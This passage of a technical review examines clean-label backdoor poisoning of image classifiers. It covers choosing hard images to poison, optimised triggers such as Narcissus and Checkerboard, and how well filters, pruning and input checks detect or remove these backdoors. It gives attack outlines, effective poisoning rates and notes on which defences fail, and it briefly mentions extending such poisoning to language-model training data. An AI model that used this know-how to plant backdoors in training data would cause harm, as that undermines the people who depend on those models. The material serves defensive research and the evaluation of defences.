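| 900 | 90 | 43.9 | 44.7 |
| 300 | 30 | 1.7 | 24.4 |
| 150 | 15 | 16.3 | 27.8 |

Even a small contributor can do harm: in the last row, 15 well-chosen images were enough to misdirect more than a quarter of the triggered signs. But class size doesn't explain the pattern. Random selection succeeded far more often with 15 images in the smallest class than with 30 in the next one up, and the gain from selection jumps from 1 point to 23 between the second and third rows. With only one class at each size, it is impossible to separate the effect of size from that of the sign itself.

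These class sizes also conflict with the stated size of the dataset. If the largest class has 1,500 images, the 14th largest has 900, the 28th largest has 300 and the smallest has 150, then all 43 together can have at most 36,750 images, not the 39,209 the paper reports. The training set was therefore probably smaller than stated, and the 150 poisoned signs were at least 0.41% of it instead of the reported 0.38%. This makes little difference to the conclusions.

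### How much of this is chance?

Nguyen and colleagues give one number for each setting in their main results, with no measure of spread and no mention of repeat runs. They report an average only for a test with the Narcissus trigger, taken over three attacks. A victim model trained twice on the same data can respond differently to a trigger, so the size of that variation matters.

Their experiment on partial access gives a rough estimate of how much the success rate varies between runs. The attacker used SIG and chose 250 aeroplanes from a fifth, half or all of the class. If the accessible part is itself a random sample, choosing 250 images at random from it is equivalent to choosing them at random from the whole class. The three success rates for random selection, 45.3%, 43.4% and 50.3%, are therefore in effect three runs of the same experiment. Their standard deviation is 3.6 points, so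 the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 5 points. This estimate is crude because it uses only three values, and the variation may be different for other triggers and datasets.

On CIFAR-10, the gain from self-supervised selection exceeds 10 points in 16 of the 18 settings, so most of these gains are unlikely to be luck by this yardstick. On GTSRB it exceeds 10 points in only two, so most of the individual gains could be luck. All 18 GTSRB gains are positive, which is reassuring, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they all depend on a single ranking of a single class. The neighbour score ignores the trigger and the victim model, so the six results at a given rate presumably come from the same selected images, and the top 5% of the ranking is also included in the top 10% and the top 20%.

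Selection still helps when only part of the class is available. With half of the class, it gave an ASR of 70.7%, 27 points higher than random selection. The gain was similar with a fifth of the class (24 points) and with all of it (26 points), and the differences between the three gains are well within chance variation.

Chance variation also affects comparisons between methods, so a difference of two or three points between two extractors, or between the two OOD variants, does not show which is better. Other papers in this field have the same problem. Wu, Sun and colleagues report ASRs of 79% and 91% in two experiments with what appears to be the same setting, a black-and-white BadNets patch on 1% of CIFAR-10 with images chosen by one of their weighted forgetting scores.

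### Is it an advantage to see the whole dataset?

Nguyen and colleagues compared their strategy with Gao and colleagues' selection by loss and concluded that full access gave no better results. With the Blended figure corrected from 66.45% to 52.90%, the neighbour score is 4 points ahead with BadNets, the loss is 5 points ahead with Blended, and the two tie with SIG.

The five-point difference could be due to chance, so the corrected comparison doesn't show that the loss is better with Blended. It does remove the neighbour score's apparent 8-point lead. The multiple-class OOD method, also in the comparison, did not beat the loss with any trigger. With SIG, both have an ASR of exactly 80.76%, which may be a coincidence or another error.

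The original claim holds in a weaker form. With supervised features, selecting images by neighbour score gave success rates of 92.1%, 60.9% and 85.4% on the three triggers at the 10% rate, each 3 to 5 points higher than selecting by loss. But a supplier could not have tested which features would work best.

A bigger problem is that Nguyen and colleagues compared against only loss-based selection. In tests by Wu, Sun and colleagues, selection by forgetting events beat selection by loss by 19 points with BadNets and 12 with Blended. If that advantage carried over, an attacker with full access would be clearly ahead with Blended. With BadNets, no method could improve much on 92%.

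The success rates in the two papers are not directly comparable, even when the selection criterion is the same. Both groups selected 500 aeroplanes by loss, added a BadNets patch and trained a ResNet18, but Nguyen and colleagues got an ASR of 88% and Wu, Sun and colleagues got 53%. Random selection gave 45% and 37%, so selecting by loss added 43 points in one study and 15 in the other. With Blended it added 21 points and 6 points. Any of several differences could explain the gap. The patches differ in design, the training schedules differ (300 epochs against 200), and the two groups may have measured the loss at different stages of training. Comparing the 92% for the neighbour score with the 72% for forgetting events would therefore compare the two groups' experiments as much as the two methods.

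Full access cannot hurt, because an attacker who sees every class can always ignore all but one and use the neighbour score. The experiment suggests that a single-class supplier can do about as well as an attacker who ranks images by loss. Because it compares only two scores, it doesn't show that knowledge of the other classes is worthless.

### Other target classes, other laboratories

Nguyen and colleagues use aeroplanes as the target class in every CIFAR-10 result for which they name one, a single person in the face results, and a single sign in nearly all the traffic-sign results. Turner and colleagues had already found that the target class matters a great deal for clean-label BadNets, and Wu, Sun and colleagues confirm that this remains true when the attacker selects hard images. For each of nine CIFAR-100 target classes, they used forgetting events to choose 20% of the class (100 images)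 to poison. The ASR ranged from 39% to 93%, with an average of 74%. They give no random baseline for each class, so we can't tell whether the gain from selection varies as much as the ASR.

The result for a single class could therefore differ from that for a typical class by tens of points in either direction. Yang, Huang and colleagues set a better example by averaging their results over five runs and attacking all ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn. Their average ASR over the ten classes was within 3 points of the figure for aeroplanes. But they chose the images to poison at random, so this stability is evidence about their trigger but not about selection.

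Independent tests of the neighbour score and the OOD methods are hard to find. Two later papers on selection cite the work but do not use it as a baseline in their main comparisons. Wu, Sun and colleagues compare their scores with random selection and the three criteria of Gao and colleagues. Yang, Chen and colleagues regard clean-label methods as complementary to their own dirty-label method.

Independent work by Wu, Sun and colleagues supports the broader idea that hard images make better poison. They found this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, using scores that need data from all the classes. The table shows the ASR in per cent for their BadNets attacks.

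| Dataset | Share of the class poisoned | Random | Loss | Gradient norm | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 7.5 | 17.8 | 25.3 | 59.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 51.5 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 79.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 50% | 17.1 | 32.2 | 31.7 | 32.3 |

On CIFAR-100, the choice of criterion makes a large difference when the attacker poisons a fifth of the class and a much smaller one when the attacker poisons half. This is partly because a random half of the class already includes about half of the images that any ranking would choose. On TinyImageNet, poisoning half of the class with a good ranking still gave an ASR of only about 32%, so selection does not make a simple patch reliable on a dataset with 200 classes.

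The datasets are another limit. CIFAR-10 and GTSRB date from around 2010, and Nguyen and colleagues used both at 32×32 pixels. At that size, a patch of a few pixels covers a noticeable part of the picture, and many hard images are hard because nobody could make out the object. In a large, sharp photograph, an image is more likely to be hard because of an unusual angle or background, and it is an open question whether the same ranking would find the most useful images to poison. Yang, Huang and colleagues attacked pretrained networks fine-tuned on 224×224 photographs and reached an ASR of 79% to 85%, but they poisoned 40% of the target class, chosen at random. Their setup would be a natural one for testing whether selection can reduce that percentage.

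## Does selection still help with stronger triggers and other kinds of data?

BadNets, Blended and SIG all use trigger patterns chosen without regard to the target class. Several groups have designed stronger triggers under limits close to those of the single-class supplier. If a strong trigger works on any handful of images, the choice of images matters much less.

### A trigger made to fit the class

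Zeng and colleagues blame the weakness of earlier clean-label attacks on their arbitrary triggers. A black-and-white square has nothing to do with birds, so the model has to learn the connection from the poisoned images alone. Their attack, Narcissus, computes a pattern that "points towards the inside of the target class". In outline, it works as follows:

1. The attacker collects public images related to the victim's task. For a face recognition system, these could be faces from the internet, of people who are not in the victim's dataset.
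2. The attacker trains a surrogate model on these images and the target-class images.
3. Using the surrogate, the attacker searches for one small pattern, the same for every image, that makes images look more typical of the target class to the model.
4. The attacker adds this pattern to a few target-class images and leaves their labels alone.

In the two-feature model, an ordinary trigger affects only *t*, whose weight has to grow in competition with the image content. A Narcissus trigger would also raise *c*, the feature that measures resemblance to the class, so the thousands of clean images that normally weaken a trigger would strengthen this one.

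On TinyImageNet, Narcissus reached an attack success rate of 85.81% with 0.05% of the training set altered. Earlier clean-label attacks reached at most 1.72% with the same share altered, although they had access to the full training data. That share is 50 images, or 10% of the target class, whereas in CIFAR-10 it would be 25 images, or 0.5% of the class.

### Choosing the images for Narcissus

An attacker can combine Zeng and colleagues' optimised trigger, Narcissus, with Nguyen and colleagues' method of choosing images. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by ranking the target-class images with a self-supervised network and adding the Narcissus trigger to easy, random or hard images. The table gives the ASR in per cent, with their SIG results on TinyImageNet for comparison.

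| Trigger and dataset | Easy images | Random images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10, 25 images | 13.1 | 56.2 | 89.7 |
| Narcissus, TinyImageNet | 1.9 | 90.4 | 95.8 |
| SIG, TinyImageNet | 2.9 | 13.8 | 38.5 |

On CIFAR-10, selection added 33 percentage points, averaged over three attacks. This gap is far larger than the chance variation estimated earlier. Selection therefore still helps with a stronger trigger when the attacker can alter only 25 images. This fits the two-feature model, in which the trained model learns almost nothing about any trigger from easy images.

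On TinyImageNet, the gain was only 5 points, which could be chance. Random selection already succeeded nine times out of ten, so there was little room for improvement. The choice of images still mattered a great deal, because poisoning the easy images failed almost completely. A random sample includes some images that are not easy, and with this trigger a few of them seem to be enough. SIG is a weaker trigger and needs more of them than a random sample contains.

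Nguyen and colleagues do not say how many TinyImageNet images they poisoned. If they used 50, as Zeng and colleagues did, this would also help explain the smaller gain, because the attacker would have chosen the hardest 10% of the class, compared with the hardest 0.5% when choosing 25 images from a CIFAR-10 class.

Reported results for Narcissus vary widely between laboratories. Wu, Sun and colleagues combined it with their weighted forgetting score and report an ASR of 96.12% on CIFAR-10 after poisoning two images. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues poisoned 20 random images and got 0.53%. That comparison held nearly all the attacks to the same tight limit on how far each pixel could change, with a separate comparison at the attacks' published settings, so the low figure is weak evidence of how Narcissus performs as designed. But the gap between the two results shows how much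 ASR depends on settings other than the choice of images.

For the same reason, the two-image result is weak evidence for selection. Measuring the ranking's contribution would require a test with two random images and the same trigger. Yang, Huang and colleagues reached 74% with their own trigger by poisoning a single random image. In any case, a single-class supplier could not compute the weighted forgetting score.

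### A trigger that differs from image to image

Refool, which Yunfei Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, imitates a photograph taken through glass. It adds a faint reflection of another picture, so the poisoned image is

*x* + *x*ᵣ ⊗ *k*,

where *x*ᵣ is the reflected picture and *k* is a filter that blurs it. Both vary between images. The model cannot simply memorise one pattern and has to learn what reflections have in common.

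On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues report an ASR of 38.02% for random selection, 51.85% for selection with a pretrained network and 51.10% for selection with out-of-distribution images. The two selection methods did about equally well, and their gains of 13 to 14 points are at the low end of those seen with the three standard triggers on this dataset. Still, the result is evidence that selection also helps with a different type of trigger.

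### Weak triggers gain the most

If selection mainly makes up for a weak trigger, the gain should grow as the trigger gets weaker. An experiment by Wu, Sun and colleagues tests this, although they designed it to find the best formula for their score. They shrank the Blended overlay from the full 32×32 image to a 20×20 square and poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 each time. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

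| Size of the overlay | Random | Loss | Forgetting events | Best weighted forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 53.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 | 84.9 |
| 28×28 | 48.5 | 58.9 | 79.5 | 83.9 |
| 24×24 | 39.5 | 54.1 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| 20×20 | 18.2 | 39.8 | 66.8 | 70.7 |

The gain over random selection rises at every step, whichever score the attacker uses. It grows from 7 to 22 points with the loss and from 17 to 49 with forgetting events. The last column can overstate the attacker's gain, because it shows the best of three formulas for each size and an attacker would have to choose one in advance, but the pattern holds without that column.

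The result was more extreme with an even weaker trigger, which reduces the number of colour levels in the image (quantisation) and is hard for a person to see. For example, if blue values from 0 to 255 may take only nine evenly spaced levels, a value of 100 becomes 96. When the trigger changed only the blue channel, random selection gave an ASR of 1.4%, or practically no backdoor. Selection by loss gave 28%, by gradient norm 38%, by forgetting events 74% and by the best weighted score 83%.

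A trigger that looks harmless when tested with random images may therefore work well with the right 500. Selection does not make every trigger effective, however, and BadNets barely worked on traffic signs even with selected images. It is unclear whether a single-class supplier could get the same benefit, because Wu, Sun and colleagues used scores that draw on all the classes, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test the quantisation trigger.

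### Choosing the images and the trigger together

Wu, Sun and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating the trigger and the choice of images as separate problems. Besides using the weighted forgetting score, they redesign the triggers, spreading the pattern unevenly across the red, green and blue channels. The eye is less sensitive to changes in blue, so the trigger can be stronger there without becoming more noticeable.

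They tested the changes separately and together on CIFAR-10. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Trigger and share of the training set poisoned | Neither | Redesigned trigger | Selected images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 1% | 20.5 | 38.7 | 70.0 | 86.2 |
| Blended, 1% | 53.4 | 60.5 | 70.7 | 84.1 |
| BadNets, 2.5% | 34.1 | 45.6 | 73.2 | 89.9 |
| Blended, 2.5% | 52.0 | 74.8 | 85.2 | 94.3 |

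In all four rows, selection helped more than the redesign, and combining them worked better than either alone. The redesign is modest, though, because it changes only the colours of the square or overlay. Narcissus shows that a trigger computed for the purpose can improve an attack far more.

Another score picks images that already contain something similar to the trigger, which makes the trigger less visible. It needs only the trigger and the images of the target class, so a single-class supplier could compute it. At the 1% rate, using it instead of random selection raised the ASR only slightly, from 20% to 21% with BadNets and from 53% to 58% with Blended. At the 2.5% rate with BadNets, the paper's results table shows an increase from 34% to 70%, but its text gives the new figure as 52%. Combining this score with the weighted forgetting score at the 1% rate raised the Blended result from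 71% to 75% but lowered the BadNets result slightly, from 70% to 67%, so choosing images that hide the trigger better evidently does not always help.

### Making images hard instead of finding hard ones

An attacker who holds mostly easy images could make them harder. Turner and colleagues did this with a classifier trained for the task, and Li and colleagues replaced that classifier with CLIP.

Their method compares an image with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a truck". It divides each similarity by the sum of all of them, which gives a share for every class. Then it searches for a faint distortion δ that makes the shares as equal as possible:

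δ = the distortion that minimises ‖*f*(*x* + δ) − (1/*C*, …, 1/*C*)‖²,

where *f* is the list of shares and *C* is the number of classes. No colour value may change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Suppose an aeroplane picture has a similarity of 0.28 to its own phrase and 0.20 to each of nine others. The sum is 2.08, so the share for "aeroplane" is 13.5% and each of the others is 9.6%. The distortion pushes all ten towards 10%. A person still sees an aeroplane, but the picture contains less evidence for the label, and the attacker then adds the trigger.

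In the clean-label single-class test on CIFAR-100 with a VGG-16 victim, suppressing the content raised the ASR by 187% for BadNets and 150% for Blended. These are relative increases, so an ASR of 10% would become 28.7% and 25%, respectively. The results are averages over five runs, which makes them more reliable than most in this field. But Li and colleagues poisoned all 500 training images in the class, which left nothing to select. The test therefore shows that suppression helps, but not whether it is better than choosing hard images or whether the two work well together. Nguyen and colleagues leave combining selection with this kind of distortion to future work.

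A single-class supplier who doesn't know the names of the other classes can't use this method. Such a supplier also can't use one of the two triggers that Li and colleagues designed with CLIP, a single pattern that makes CLIP assign the target label to the images. This trigger therefore resembles Narcissus with CLIP as a ready-made surrogate.

Their other trigger requires no class names. It starts from the entanglement problem, in which a network's response to a trigger depends on the picture underneath. The attacker looks for a pattern that minimises

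−sim(*x* + δ, *x*₁ + δ) / sim(*x* + δ, *x*),

where *x* and *x*₁ are different images and sim is the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. The expression is low when two different pictures look alike to CLIP once they carry the pattern, and when each looks unlike its own clean version. The pattern should therefore stand out from whatever content it lies on.

Against VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, this trigger had an ASR of 98.8% for an attacker with images of every class, compared with 87.8% for BadNets. In the clean-label single-class test, suppression increased its ASR by 229%, or 3.29 times the original. Since ASR cannot exceed 100%, the trigger alone must have achieved at most about 30%. A trigger that is nearly perfect for an attacker with images of every class can therefore be weak for a supplier of one class, even if the supplier poisons every image.

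### A strong trigger that needs no selection

Narcissus and the CLIP triggers require a surrogate model and a search. Yang, Huang and colleagues derive their Checkerboard trigger mathematically. The attacker only has to know that the victim classifies natural images.

They reason that a trigger is easy to learn if it shifts images in a direction in which natural images rarely vary. For a pattern δ of strength α, they measure this by

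separation = (α²/2) · δᵀΣ⁻¹δ,

where Σ describes how pixel values vary together in natural images. The attacker does not know Σ, so Yang, Huang and colleagues replace it with a simple assumption, that neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. If *g*ᵢ is the change to the brightness of pixel *i*, between −1 and 1, the task becomes to maximise

λ · the sum of (*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ)² over all neighbouring pixels + β · the sum of *g*ᵢ² over all pixels,

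with λ and β positive. The solution follows almost at once. Each squared difference is at most 4, when one pixel goes fully up and its neighbour fully down, and each *g*ᵢ² is at most 1. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel like a chessboard reaches every maximum simultaneously. In a 2×2 image, its four neighbouring pairs contribute 16 to the first sum, while vertical stripes contribute 8 and an even brightening contributes nothing.

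This derivation shows only that the pattern is the most unusual one under the assumption about neighbouring pixels. Yang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are needed to test whether a network learns to associate it with a label. They added the pattern faintly across each poisoned image, unlike the small checkerboard patch that Nguyen and colleagues used for BadNets. They chose the images at random and trained a ResNet18 on four datasets. CelebA-8 contains faces sorted into eight classes by make-up, smile and open mouth, and IN-100 contains 100 ImageNet classes at 224×224 pixels.

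| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of the target class | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 96.4% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.04% | 100% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 40% | 83.8% |

Under the same limits, SIG reached at most 7.2% on any of the four datasets. The trigger was equally strong in training and in use. In some other tests, the attacker made the trigger stronger in use than in training, which doesn't make it less stealthy during training. This raised the ASR on IN-100 to 98%.

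Nguyen and colleagues reached at most 94% with BadNets and 500 deliberately chosen CIFAR-10 images. Checkerboard did slightly better with 20 random ones. The two groups of researchers trained their models differently, but Checkerboard needed 25 times fewer images, a much larger reduction than selection has achieved with BadNets. A single-class supplier who can use any trigger therefore gains more from a better trigger than from better images, at least on CIFAR-10.

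Yang, Huang and colleagues did not try selection, but it could still matter where Checkerboard is less successful. Against a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the ASR was only 36% with 20 poisoned images and 54% with 100. On IN-100, using 13% more poisoned images (520 instead of 460) raised the ASR from 59% to 84%, so even a slightly better choice of images might make a large difference. On CIFAR-10 with the standard triggers, selected images worked as well as two to four times as many random ones.

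The attacker also cannot always choose the trigger. Checkerboard alternates from pixel to pixel, so it requires exact control over the image file, and a camera would probably not reproduce it. An attacker who has to use sunglasses or a sticker cannot switch to Checkerboard, but can still choose which photographs to poison.

### Beyond image classification

Nguyen and colleagues tested selection only on image classifiers. They suggest extending it to image segmentation, question answering and image generation, and to the training data of large language models. The neighbour score is not specific to images, and feature extractors also exist for text, sound and program code. It is not known whether unusual items in these fields also have labels that are hard to learn.

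Malware detection suits a clean-label attack by a supplier of one class, because the target class would be harmless software, which anyone can publish. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs, and later to a malicious one so that the detector lets it through. Xutong Wang and colleagues (2025) study clean-label attacks on such detectors in *Not All Benignware Are Alike*, which Wu, Sun and colleagues list among the methods that poison hard examples instead of random ones. Li and colleagues count a clean-label attack by Wei Guo, Benedetta Tondi and Mauro Barni (2023) among the work on choosing efficient poison. That attack targets a system that checks whether a face is live or a recording. Selecting which examples to poison has thus spread beyond ordinary photo classification, but gains measured on CIFAR-10 can't be used to predict its effect there, since these detectors have two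 classes and the attacker needs a substitute for only one missing class.

With text, selecting the hardest examples could undermine the main advantage of a clean-label attack, which is that the labels look correct to a person checking them. If the target class is "positive review", the hard examples will include lukewarm or sarcastic reviews, and the checker may think that some of them are mislabelled. The same can happen with images, but people can still recognise an aeroplane photographed from a strange angle.

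In active learning, the victim's model helps select the training data. It repeatedly picks the examples it is least certain about from a large unlabelled collection, and people label them. An attacker who contributes to the collection cannot set the labels, so the attack has to work with correct ones. Hard images should help the attacker both because the model is more likely to pick them and because they make better poison once picked. However, the model scores the images with the trigger already on them. A trigger that makes an image look more typical of its class, as the Narcissus trigger does, could lower the model's uncertainty and keep the image out of the training set.

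## Which defences detect or remove selectively poisoned images?

A victim can filter the training data, change how the model trains, inspect or repair the finished model, or check each input while the model is in use. Nguyen and colleagues tried fourteen such defences against their attack, mostly with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the attack can bypass several representative defences and that selecting the images does not make it less stealthy. The results are more mixed than this suggests, partly because some defences may miss the backdoor however the attacker chose the images, while others may work when the attacker picks images at random but fail when the attacker selects them. Only the second kind of failure would make selection a problem for defenders beyond raising the attack's success rate.

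### Filtering the training data

Most filters train a model on the suspect data and examine the vectors it computes for the images. Activation Clustering splits the vectors of each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as poisoned. It caught no poisoned images in nine tests covering three triggers and three ways of choosing the images, so the selection method made no difference to detection.

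Spectral Signatures looks for the direction *v* in which the vectors of a class vary most and discards the images that lie furthest along it, as measured by

score(*x*) = ((*z* − *μ*)·*v*)²,

where *z* is the image's vector and *μ* the class average. SPECTRE estimates the average and the spread in a way that a few odd images cannot distort, then rescales the vectors so that small deviations stand out. ASSET needs some trusted images. It trains a model to do well on them and badly on the suspect data, so the two aims roughly cancel out on clean images while poisoned ones keep a high loss.

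The table shows the percentage of poisoned images that each filter caught. To catch them, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE also discarded 50% of the clean images, and ASSET discarded between 46% and 62%.

| Trigger | How the attacker chose the images | SPECTRE | Spectral Signatures | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Random | 35 | 33 | 71 |
| | Neighbour score | 41 | 58 | 62 |
| | OOD surrogate | 28 | 39 | 42 |
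| Blended | Random | 77 | 76 | 33 |
| | Neighbour score | 56 | 53 | 57 |
| | OOD surrogate | 58 | 54 | 36 |
| SIG | Random | 39 | 46 | 70 |
| | Neighbour score | 38 | 51 | 33 |
| | OOD surrogate | 36 | 35 | 98 |

The share of poisoned images a defence catches has to be judged against the share of clean images it discards, because discarding half the dataset at random would also catch about half the poisoned images. The paper gives the number of poisoned images as 10% of the class, or 500, but the figures for SPECTRE and Spectral Signatures fit 250. Assuming 250, the discarded images add up to 25,000 in every row of the table, exactly half of the CIFAR-10 training set, whereas the totals vary from row to row if 500 is used.

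Discarding half the data at random would remove 125 of the 250 poisoned images on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 images, or 3 percentage points. If a difference of two standard deviations counts as clear, SPECTRE and Spectral Signatures did clearly better than chance in four of 18 tests and clearly worse in nine. A filter that does worse than chance raises the share of poisoned images in the dataset. With BadNets on random images, SPECTRE left 162 poisoned images among the remaining 25,000, or 0.65%, up from 0.50% before filtering.

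A filter that removed half of the poisoned images would not be enough, even if it removed no clean ones. If 500 images had been selected for poisoning, 250 would remain, and with that many, BadNets and SIG succeeded more than 75% of the time against an undefended ResNet18.

ASSET caught 98% of the poisoned images when the attacker had selected them using an OOD surrogate. This is the only result in the table that would nearly eliminate the poison, but the filter also discarded 54% of the clean images. With the same trigger, ASSET caught 70% of randomly chosen images and 33% of those selected by neighbour score. Across the table, selection sometimes makes poisoned images harder to detect and sometimes easier, with no consistent pattern.

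Cognitive Distillation examines one image at a time. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method searches for the smallest part of an image that still produces the same output from the model. An unusually small part is suspicious because a small trigger can be enough to produce the output alone. Nguyen and colleagues report the method's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the training images, choosing which images to poison by neighbour score lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.80 with SIG but raised it from 0.50 to 0.66 with Blended. With BadNets, the AUC was about 0.75 either way.

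When poisoned images are rare, even a detector with a high AUC can flag far more clean images than poisoned ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. In a dataset with 500 poisoned and 49,500 clean images, it flags 450 poisoned and 4,950 clean ones, so 11 out of every 12 flagged images are clean.

### Changing the training and repairing the model

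Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) finds the images with the lowest loss early in training and then makes the model unlearn them. This suits dirty-label attacks, in which the model learns the trigger quickly. Selective clean-label attacks deliberately poison images that are hard to learn, so ABL may miss them.

Four other defences change a finished model:

- Fine-pruning removes the parts of the network that respond least to clean images, on the theory that they serve the trigger.
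- Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP) removes the parts whose weights make them unusually sensitive to changes in the input, and needs no data.
- FT-SAM continues the training on a small clean dataset with an optimiser that favours solutions where small parameter changes hardly affect the loss.
- Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) makes the model forget some clean images, restores its performance, and uses what happens during the restoration to decide which parts to remove.

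Nguyen and colleagues plot the fine-pruning results for SIG but don't give the values. They report that the attack resisted fine-pruning and that selected images kept a higher ASR than random ones. The table gives their results for the other defences in per cent, where "selected" means chosen by neighbour score. The first row comes from their main experiments with 10% of the class poisoned. It is a fair comparison only if the defence tests used the same rate, and they don't state that rate.

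| Defence | Clean accuracy | BadNets, random | BadNets, selected | Blended, random | Blended, selected | SIG, random | SIG, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 95 | 45.0 | 91.7 | 37.6 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 80.6 |
| ABL | 79–84 | 16.6 | 68.0 | 28.8 | 35.5 | – | – |
| CLP | 94 | 13.1 | 85.8 | 28.9 | 49.3 | – | – |
| FT-SAM | 89–92 | 31.5 | 74.1 | 31.4 | 39.7 | 54.9 | 71.9 |
| RNP | 86–90 | 20.7 | 23.1 | 42.6 | 52.4 | 60.6 | 69.1 |

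RNP is a clear exception to the claim that the attack survives. It cut the ASR of selected BadNets images from 92% to 23%, almost as low as for random images, but did nothing against Blended. FT-SAM weakened the attack with all three triggers without stopping it, lowering the ASR by 18 points for BadNets, 13 for Blended and 9 for SIG. ABL also helped, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 10 to 16 points, which would make the model useless for many purposes.

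In all ten comparisons, the attack with selected images had the higher ASR after the defence. But it also had the higher ASR before it, so this alone doesn't show that selection makes a backdoor more resistant. A fairer measure is the share of the original ASR that remains after the defence. With BadNets, CLP left 29% for random images and 94% for selected ones, while RNP left 46% for random images and 25% for selected ones. Selection left a larger share in four comparisons and a smaller share in six, so there is no general sign that it makes a backdoor harder to remove in proportion to its strength.

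### Inspecting the model and checking its inputs

Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class. It reports a backdoor if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, which corresponds to an anomaly index above 2. The index stayed between 0.7 and 1.4 for all three triggers, whether the poisoned images were random or selected. Because the method looks for patches, it could be expected to miss Blended and SIG, but it also missed BadNets, whose trigger is a patch.

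Other defences examine each input once the model is in use. STRIP alters the input, for example by overlaying other images, and checks how much the prediction varies. A strong trigger should keep the prediction fixed. With SIG, the only trigger tested, clean and triggered inputs behaved similarly whether the attacker had picked the images to poison randomly or selectively.

SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and IBD-PSC multiplies some of the model's parameters. In both cases, a prediction that doesn't change is a sign of a trigger. The table gives their AUC.

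| Trigger | How the attacker chose the images | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Random | 0.611 | 0.999 |
| | Neighbour score | 0.487 | 0.999 |
| | OOD surrogate | 0.530 | 0.995 |
| Blended | Random | 0.742 | 0.861 |
| | Neighbour score | 0.612 | 0.523 |
| | OOD surrogate | 0.687 | 0.848 |
| SIG | Random | 0.468 | 0.788 |
| | Neighbour score | 0.464 | 0.728 |
| | OOD surrogate | 0.543 | 0.869 |

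Nguyen and colleagues write that both methods are ineffective against clean-label attacks at low poisoning rates, but in their own results IBD-PSC separates inputs with the BadNets patch from clean inputs almost perfectly. This matters because a patch is the most practical of the three triggers to use in front of a camera. But they tested a pattern added to image files, and a real sticker may behave differently.

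Selection made detection harder most clearly with the Blended attack. When images were chosen by neighbour score, IBD-PSC's AUC fell from 0.861 to 0.523, close to random guessing. Choosing images with an OOD surrogate hardly changed its performance, and made detection slightly easier with the SIG attack.

### An independent comparison

Han and colleagues tested the same attack with its official code, poisoning 10% of one CIFAR-10 class and averaging over ten runs. They filtered the dataset with each defence, then trained a new ResNet18 on what remained. The table gives the ASR and the range of clean accuracy in per cent.

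| Defence | Clean accuracy | Selected BadNets | Selected Blended | Selected SIG | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5–95.2 | 89.7 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 91.2 |
| Activation Clustering | 90.2–94.7 | 89.2 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 4.3 |
| SPECTRE | 90.5–94.3 | 89.6 | 56.1 | 76.1 | 12.4 |
| Confusion Training | 91.5–94.8 | 80.7 | 56.8 | 76.1 | 9.9 |
| SAGE | 92.8–94.9 | 27.2 | 46.2 | 34.0 | 13.1 |
| FLARE | 45.9–55.1 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 4.5 |

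Confusion Training adds mislabelled clean images to the training data. The model then fits clean images poorly but can still fit poisoned ones by their trigger, which makes the poisoned images detectable.

Activation Clustering failed here too. It removed the Narcissus backdoor almost completely, so clean labels alone do not explain the failure. We cannot tell from this comparison whether selecting the images caused it, because Han and colleagues did not test the three standard triggers on random images. With the Blended trigger and no defence, their attack succeeded 94% of the time, compared with the 53% that Nguyen and colleagues report at the same poisoning rate. Nobody has explained this gap, and the attack may be harder to defend against than the original results suggest.

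FLARE had the lowest attack success rates. It is a filter that combines unusual activations from all layers of the network, sorts the whole dataset into two clusters and discards the more stable one. *FLARE* (2024) reports that it works against 22 backdoor attacks, but in this comparison it discarded so much useful data that the new model misclassified about half of the ordinary test images. Its low success rates therefore count for little, because deleting the whole dataset would also stop any poisoning attack.

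SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, offers the best compromise in the table, but it needs a head start. The defender must have 22 verified images, two clean ones from each class and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. SAGE compares every other image *x* with them and estimates the probability of poison as

*ĝ*(*x*) = (sum of e^(τ·sim(*x*, *x*ⱼ)) over the verified poisoned images) / (the same sum over all verified images),

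where sim is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors and τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. It removes images with an estimate of 0.5 or more. The feature extractor comes from training on CIFAR-100, so the poisoned data cannot influence it.

SAGE reduced the ASR to between 27% and 46% for the selected images, while clean accuracy stayed above 94%. On average, about a third of the triggered inputs still succeeded. A buyer who has already confirmed two poisoned images knows that the supplier is dishonest or has been hacked, and could reject the whole delivery. SAGE is therefore more useful for limiting the damage after poisoning is discovered than for detecting it.

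### Defences against small amounts of poison

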